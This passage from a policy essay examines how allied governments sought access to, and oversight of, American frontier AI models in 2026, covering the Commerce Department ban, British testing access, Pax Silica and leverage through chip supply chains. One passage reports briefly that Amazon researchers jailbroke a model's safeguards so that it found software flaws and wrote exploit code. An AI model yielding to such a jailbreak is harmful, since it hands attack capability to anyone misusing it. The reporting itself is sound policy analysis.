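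### What a parliament would need to know

Before approving an AI agreement, members of Norway's parliament would need to see the whole text, including any secret annexes. They would want to know which uses of a model require Norway's consent and who decides when a case is too urgent for consultation. If the agreement is worded as loosely as NATO's treaty, they could be approving uses that nobody has thought of yet.

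They would also need to know whether Washington will treat their committee as a third party. The German inquiry found out how Washington would treat it only after the BND had been using the American list for years. Norway would have a better chance of getting its committee access before signing, while the United States still wanted something from Norway.

The committee's members would have to understand what the models can do, and the American tests that measure this are partly classified. One staff member could not interpret the test results alone. The committee would need technical experts with security clearance who do not work for the ministry they are checking.

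After an operation, the committee could learn a lot from the dates. If the president approved the attack on Monday and called Oslo on Tuesday, Norway received advance notice, even if the minister calls it consultation. The committee would also need to know how Norway answered, what it contributed, and whether the Americans kept to any conditions. An expert like the one who read the selector list could check the American records for the committee, but would be much more useful if free to report names and targets as well as categories.

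Most of this could stay secret for a time, but voters would need to know that the agreement exists, what kinds of operation it covers and how often their government has said yes or no. Otherwise they could not tell whether their prime minister had argued against an attack or had never been consulted by the president.

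## Who decides which allies may use American models

In 2026 several allied governments wanted permission to use or test the best American models, which is more basic than having a part in American military decisions. At first Anthropic mostly decided who got permission, but during the year the US government took over many of these decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Result for allies |
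|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Give Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only | Anthropic | Britain could test it, but EU bodies could not |
| 2 June | Add about 150 organisations | Anthropic, after talks with US officials | New users in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Bar all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Everyone lost both models |
| 26 June | Let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | None, because the partners were American |
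| 30 June | Lift the ban | Commerce Department | Fable 5 returned, but partners abroad still waited for Mythos 5 |
| September | Ask companies to keep new models from British testers | White House | Britain lost early access |
| October | Withdraw that request | Trump administration, reportedly | Britain regained early access |

### Europe's wait for Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because hackers could have used its ability to find software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix important software before attackers found the flaws. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's description of the programme, names eleven launch partners besides the company itself, all of them American, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. It also mentions more than 40 other organisations.

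Britain got early access to Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, was already running its own tests in April. Authorities in the rest of Europe knew almost nothing about the model at the time, the technology site The Decoder reported. The Bank of England had also received a briefing, but no EU institution could use the model, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*.

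The EU's lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos model was a practical problem, because the model had found flaws in financial software that banks across the euro area use, and nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. The European Central Bank called the banks together to discuss the risk, finance ministers demanded access, and the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to lobby Anthropic, as TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* described.

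At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It was worried about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Anthropic expanded the programme about five weeks later, after what it called close collaboration with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, many of which supply software for power, water, health care and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body with access, and that Anthropic told the European Commission this over the weekend before the announcement.

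European pressure therefore probably worked, but it took almost eight weeks. By then the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Europeans were also lobbying a company, which could agree without a change in American policy, although doing so became much harder ten days later.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said US officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

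Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those from allied countries, those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

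There is no public sign that any ally was told in advance. Anthropic itself got almost no notice, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

In his letter, Lutnick said the government's reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models. The alarm started when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

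Anthropic later tested the same requests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the ban did little to keep this particular ability from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to press reports cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

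The government had a better case than these findings suggest, because it had to decide before anyone had properly checked the report. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and a hole in Fable's safeguards might have exposed the same abilities to anyone with an account, so suspending access while experts investigated was a defensible precaution. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who blamed the company's own publicity, saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

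A ban based on nationality was a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak and a Russian spy could use an American's account. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not understand why it would let advanced chips go to China but ban Britain from using American models.

The order's legal basis was also strained. One of the rules Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners worldwide. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

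### "Trusted partners" at the G7

Allied governments tried diplomacy, with Starmer asking for an exemption for British citizens and companies. A US official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, would be "completely illogical". The official also said Washington was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere (*Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

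The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use advanced models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The White House promised only to keep "an open line of communication" with allies. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had said on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

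The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were due to join the leaders for lunch on the last day. In April or May, a European leader could have used such a lunch to ask Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for access to Mythos Preview, but in June Amodei could not legally have given a foreign government Mythos 5 without the Commerce Department's permission.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5, but they were American. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a Danish engineer at an American company on the list could use Mythos 5 again before the Danish government could.

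Commerce lifted the ban on both models four days later. Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give US agencies earlier access to important new models, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the government had been making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic made no similar promises to allied governments, although it hoped the arrangement would become a template for coordination between countries.

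Allied complaints may have helped to end the ban, but there were also strong American objections. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter against it, and members of Congress had sent Lutnick questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The settlement dealt entirely with American concerns. Fable 5 came back for customers worldwide on 1 July, so British and Canadian users gained no advantage over users in countries without an American alliance.

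Access to Mythos 5 remained more restricted, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend it to partners abroad. The Tunisian site Noqta reported that Lutnick had also warned that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders met in Ankara a week after the ban ended. By then, European allies were frustrated by Washington's changes of direction and wanted access to the models that were best at hacking. But two days before the meeting, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) predicted that the official programme would barely mention the subject. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO had to adapt to AI and that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first.

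NATO would have been a natural place for allies to ask what the United States was doing with these models. The NSA and CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, had been testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. The espionage could affect allies directly, since the NSA has reportedly spied on European politicians before. But allies' public demands were for access to the models.

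### The dispute over British testing

Britain had the best access of any ally until September, when Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute. It was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model for British testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day.

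A senior administration official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said Washington had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing a model with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This concern was serious because Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours in an earlier government test, and each additional group of testers is another possible source of leaks.

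The policy could still leave Britain exposed, because US agencies would have the new model to themselves for a time and could learn what it can do to British networks before British officials did. The official's claim about past practice is also hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the British institute worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. US agencies may have gone first then, but Anthropic's account does not give the order.

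The British had no legal right to object. Companies had always given the institute early access voluntarily, so they could stop at any time. Washington's request to the companies was apparently voluntary too, but Anthropic had good reason to comply, because it had just been through the June shutdown and the government could impose export controls again.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither the administration nor the two companies that had received the request immediately confirmed this when Reuters asked (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).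 Neither government seems to have published the new terms since then, so it is unclear how early the institute receives models or whether US agencies still test them first.

If the report is right, Britain won back its access in about two and a half weeks. Narayan's lobbying may not have been the only cause. The administration was becoming more interested in AI safety, and two days earlier its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. US agencies might also have finished their own tests. Even so, this is the best evidence from 2026 that an ally's objection changed an American decision about AI.

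Britain had unusual advantages. Its testers are skilled and had worked with American testers on Chinese models, so Washington had something to lose by excluding them. Denmark has no comparable institute. The dispute was also about a delay in testing, which Washington could end without giving up much.

The restored access may not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, the gap that *AI 2027* described. Britain heard from the NSA about the cryptographic weaknesses that unreleased American models found, so British testing apparently had not revealed them.

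### Whether Washington has a "kill switch"

For years some Europeans have worried that Washington has a "kill switch", the power to turn off American technology that other countries depend on. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) treated the June order as confirming this fear. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown. He argues that officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool. He adds that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could find less self-destructive ways than ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop serving them.

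Reiners is probably right about the motive for the June order. The order cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and Washington made no public demand of any ally in return for lifting it. By contrast, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in 2025 and resumed after Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal.

His argument about cost is less convincing. The June shutdown was expensive because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. By September it was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so it could exclude allies without interrupting service to its American customers. Cutting off one small ally would cost even less. If Washington barred Danes from Fable, Anthropic would lose very little income, but Danish hospitals that relied on the model might be in serious trouble.

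A cut-off can also harm an ally when nobody meant it as coercion. If an official in Washington misread a security report, the ally's hospitals would lose the model as suddenly as they would in a deliberate cut-off. Pettit would describe such dependence as domination.

Reiners thinks Europeans have some reason to worry. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. He didn't get even an informal one. Reiners wants the United States to offer such a guarantee, partly because the fear of a kill switch encourages Europeans to look for other suppliers.

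He also writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. That is too strong, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July and Britain had reportedly regained its testing access two days before his article appeared. The claim is more accurate for the models with the fewest safeguards against hacking, because foreign organisations had to wait for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

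A guarantee of access might not have prevented the June order, because Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for security emergencies and would have called the jailbreak one. Allies would be better protected if the agreement also required the United States to show them the evidence within a day or two and let their experts examine it. British experts could have done this in June, since they had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards.

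### What the allies did not ask for

In these disputes, Starmer wanted an exemption, the EU wanted a guarantee of supply, and Narayan wanted early testing. No ally publicly demanded a say over how the United States itself uses the models, and none is known to have gained one. A government might have raised American military or intelligence uses in secret, since both sides would have reasons to keep such a conversation quiet.

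Allies had understandable reasons to ask for access first. Their banks and power companies needed to repair their software quickly, and a company or an official could solve that problem with a single decision. Getting a say over American operations would have required a long negotiation with a president who had little reason to agree. Allies might also have feared that raising the subject would make it harder to get the model.

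Britain's testing comes closest to giving an ally influence over the models themselves. If British experts break a safeguard before a model's release, the company can repair it, which changes what ordinary customers everywhere can do with the model. But the US government does not have to use the version they get. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and an agency could ask for a version with fewer still.

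Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, promised at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common international safety standards. Such standards could give other governments some influence over how American companies build and test models, though Trump thinks the companies should largely police themselves. American agencies would still be free to use the finished models as they liked unless the standards also covered military and intelligence work.

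Access could still help an ally that later wanted a say. If Norwegian experts had tested the model in the drone-factory example, they would know that it could plan such an attack, and Norway's ministers could ask Washington specific questions about when it might do so. The experts could also use the model to protect Norwegian factories from similar attacks.

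## Whether chips, data centres and markets give allies leverage

When allies asked for American models in 2026, none publicly threatened to withhold anything in return, even though the United States needs allied machines, chemicals and chips to keep its lead in computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think no amount of American investment could quickly replace what allies supply.

### What the American lead needs from abroad

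ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies make many other chipmaking tools and most of the advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that the printing requires. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all AI processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory those processors need. American companies design most of the processors and sell software and tools to everyone else in the supply chain.

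An embargo would slow the building of new data centres, but those that already have their chips could keep running. How soon construction slowed would depend on what the ally withheld. The timings below are rough because no ally has tried an embargo on the United States.

| What allies supply | When an embargo would hurt the US | Cost to the ally | Reach of American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Within months if ASML stopped repairs, over a year if it only stopped deliveries | Severe for ASML, which sells almost everything abroad | Strong, through American parts |
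| Japanese chemicals and tools | Within months, as factories used up their stocks | Lost sales and a quarrel with its main protector | Strong for many tools, weaker for chemicals |
| Taiwanese processors | Within weeks | Possibly ruinous, since Taiwan relies on American arms | Strong, through American tools and software |
| South Korean memory | Within weeks | Lost sales and a quarrel with its main protector | Strong, through American tools |
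| Allied customers and investors | Slowly, as revenue and funding fell | Immediate for users who have no substitute | Weak, but Washington can retaliate with tariffs |

Memory would run short especially fast because it is already scarce. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* cites a forecast that data centres will account for 70% of demand for memory chips in 2026.

ASML's monopoly would be hard to use against the United States alone, though it looks like the strongest leverage allies have. In December the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, proposed that Europe stop selling ASML machines to the United States unless Europe got access to advanced American models. Such a ban would mainly hurt chip factories in the United States, such as Intel's, while most AI processors would keep arriving from Taiwan. To slow American AI quickly,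 the Dutch would have to cut off factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which are not part of the dispute.

ASML would suffer too. The company said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe this year, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. Its chief executive says the United States buys 80% of advanced chips (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*), so even ASML's Asian customers depend on American buyers.

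American export law can cover a foreign product if it contains American parts or if its maker used American technology. The US government can therefore forbid ASML to sell certain machines to China. It can't use the same law to make ASML sell machines to Intel, but if ASML refused, it could retaliate by withholding American parts. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for EUV machines, and without that light source ASML could not finish new ones for any customer.

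In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials needed by chipmakers in South Korea, another American ally. The factories kept running, and South Korea looked for other suppliers and paid companies to make the materials at home. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed a settlement of the dispute. The controls may have contributed to that proposal, but it came almost four years after they began.

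### The controls of 2023 and the MATCH Act

So far, Washington has used the supply chain to pressure its allies more than they have used it to pressure Washington. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling advanced chipmaking tools to China. Dutch and Japanese companies could have made some of those sales instead, so American officials pressed both governments to adopt similar rules. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023.

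The Dutch had kept EUV machines from China since 2019. In June 2023 they announced that ASML would also need a licence to export its best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. American officials had brought US support for Ukraine into the negotiations, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, and the Dutch could expect little help from the rest of the EU.

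The Dutch company ASML kept selling less advanced DUV machines to China, and its sales there rose as customers stocked up. A Citi analyst told Fortune (2023) that losing sales of the most advanced DUV machines would not meaningfully change the company's long-term growth.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would leave the Dutch much less to negotiate over. The Netherlands and Japan would have to tighten their export controls on China or face American restrictions on their companies' equipment. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill, and Tech Policy Press took their decision to lobby rather than apply pressure as a sign that Washington has the leverage.

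The Dutch position hardened on 26 November, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU, according to reports relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

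The Netherlands could also threaten to let ASML sell more to China. Umair Ghori of Bond University argues that the balance of leverage would shift "overnight" if the Dutch softened their export controls. This threat is more believable than an embargo because ASML would gain from the sales. But the sales would help China catch up, which Dutch citizens have their own reasons to fear. Washington could also use its power over American parts to block many of them.

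### The rule that sorted allies into tiers

Allies have some leverage as customers, mainly because American companies want to sell to them. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule dividing the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Most other countries faced limits, and China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

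Nineteen of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group. Poland and the European Commission protested, and so did Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

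Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered more than Poland's complaint. But Nvidia lobbied partly because it wanted foreign customers, so the allies' demand for chips still helped them by giving them a powerful supporter in Washington. Allied governments in Risse's cases similarly worked with sympathetic American officials.

Europe's market of 450 million consumers also pushes American technology companies to follow European rules at home and abroad, according to the law firm Steptoe. Washington has responded by linking lower steel tariffs to looser digital regulation. Many European governments and companies run on American clouds, so Europeans would find it hard to stop buying American services suddenly. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports that if Washington cut off those clouds, services might continue for at least six months, which would leave some time for diplomacy.

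### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a pact to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other supplies that AI requires. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Greece, Finland and Sweden had joined by June 2026. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that France had described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join as a bloc. It adds that the European Commission had confirmed with the State Department that the Pax Silica declaration was not legally binding.

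Reiners writes that France dropped its objections after the EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on products such as ASML's machines. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, while the American ban on foreigners using Anthropic's newest models was still in force. It signed without the guarantee of future chips and models that its negotiator had requested, even though the EU had agreed in its trade deal with Washington to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

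The MATCH Act shows that the administration's assurance on export controls may be worth little, because an informal promise does not bind Congress. The European Parliament had no chance to point this out beforehand. *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that Parliament held no debate before EU ambassadors authorised the signature, and that nobody published an assessment of the pact's likely effects.

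On 15 November the United States signed a further declaration in San Francisco with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they should protect, from chipmaking tools to ports, and called the task "a shared endeavour" (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The text creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

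Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign the AI supply chain security declaration within days, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The United States had already signed it with nine other countries. Some EU governments feared that its broad wording could limit their own technology policy.

The declaration proposes five working groups: innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. These could give allies a regular forum for objecting to American trade policy, but none is meant to discuss American military or intelligence uses of AI. The pact's members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so it is not a coalition of democracies.

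### Whether allies do better together

Several allies are working with one another as well as with Washington. According to Reiners, the EU and Canada want to band together, partly to strengthen their bargaining position. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October. They will share information about frontier models, including through the Five Eyes, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). On 12 November Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent to explore joint testing and secure computing for public services (Teige, *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*, 2026).

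These agreements could give Norway some of the expertise it would need to ask Washington good questions. They can't guarantee Norwegian or British testers access to an unreleased American model, because the company or the White House can still refuse.

In Paris on 9 November, the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, signed an agreement directly with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller firms. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and to supporting independent testing "where appropriate". The commitment on internal use addresses, on paper, the gap that worried allies in *AI 2027*. But the US government did not sign, and the text does not restrict military or intelligence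 uses.

Allies could also combine their data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do serious damage if it could credibly take that share offline. The EU's small share might be enough, but its 27 governments would have to agree to use it. They did not join Pax Silica together at first. Greece, Finland and Sweden signed early, which put pressure on the rest.

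Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that separate blocs would be too small to compete with China or would tie democracies to partners with different values, such as the Emirates, with whom France plans data centres. They use this argument to support a coalition led by Washington, which has an obvious interest in dealing with allies one at a time. Still, Poland and Estonia rely on American troops against Russia, and France is much less likely than they are to lose a lot of American goodwill.

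### Models that Washington cannot switch off

An ally with its own model would have less to fear from losing an American one. Europe has Mistral, a French developer, and Canada has Cohere. In June the European Commission proposed measures to strengthen European chips, cloud computing and AI. The think tank ECFR argues in *Get over your X* that Europe needs only "just enough" capability in key areas to escape its dependence, while Meyers (2026) would prefer that Europe build technologies the rest of the world can't do without. A modest European model would protect Europe against a threat to cut off American ones, but to make such threats itself, Europe would need a technology that others depend on, like ASML's chipmaking machines.

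Segal doubts that AI sovereignty is realistic for middle powers. If AI speeds up its own development, they could keep falling further behind. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Construction is slow in Europe. A large German data centre takes about 42 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. Money is not the main obstacle, since Norway's state fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

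Open-weight models are a faster option. A Danish hospital could download one, run it on its own machines and keep using it whatever Washington or the model's developer did later. The best ones are mostly Chinese. Reiners calls them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, though their lower scores on the newest tests suggest that they match American models on ordinary tasks but not on the hardest ones. A downloaded model also needs updates, and it could contain flaws that are hard to find.

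Even an inferior alternative can improve a buyer's terms. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that a shortage would only help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. If the fear of losing customers softened American policy towards a rival, it could do the same for allies. But choosing Chinese models could provoke Washington and divide the allies, because those that feel most threatened by Russia or China would be the least willing to use them. It seems more sensible for allies to keep open-weight models as a backup for hospitals and public offices, and to use American models for work such as cyber defence, where quality matters most.

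### Trade terms and the use of AI

Almost all of this bargaining has concerned who may buy, sell or use technology. Such leverage would be a poor way to stop the attack on the drone factories. The model in Texas would run on chips that the United States already owns, and the attack would be over long before a Dutch embargo caused a shortage. A government would also be unlikely to risk its largest company and its alliance with Washington over one cyberattack that it might not even know about.

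Allies could get more leverage from chips and markets if they bargained in advance for a consultation procedure. The Dutch could offer to keep restricting sales to China if Washington promised to consult them before destructive cyberattacks. Japan and South Korea could attach the same condition to closer cooperation on supplies. Washington has a reason to listen, because it will need their help for years to stay ahead of China. If Washington broke its promise, a threat to respond gradually, such as with slower licences or looser controls on one type of machine, would also be more credible than a threat of a total embargo.

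The supplier countries would have to want a say in American operations enough to ask for it, and each such request would compete with requests for lower tariffs or secure access to models. Denmark and Norway make no irreplaceable part of an AI chip, so they would need the Dutch, Japanese or South Koreans to bargain for them. If the MATCH Act passed, the Dutch would have less to offer, because Washington could restrict ASML's sales to China without their consent.
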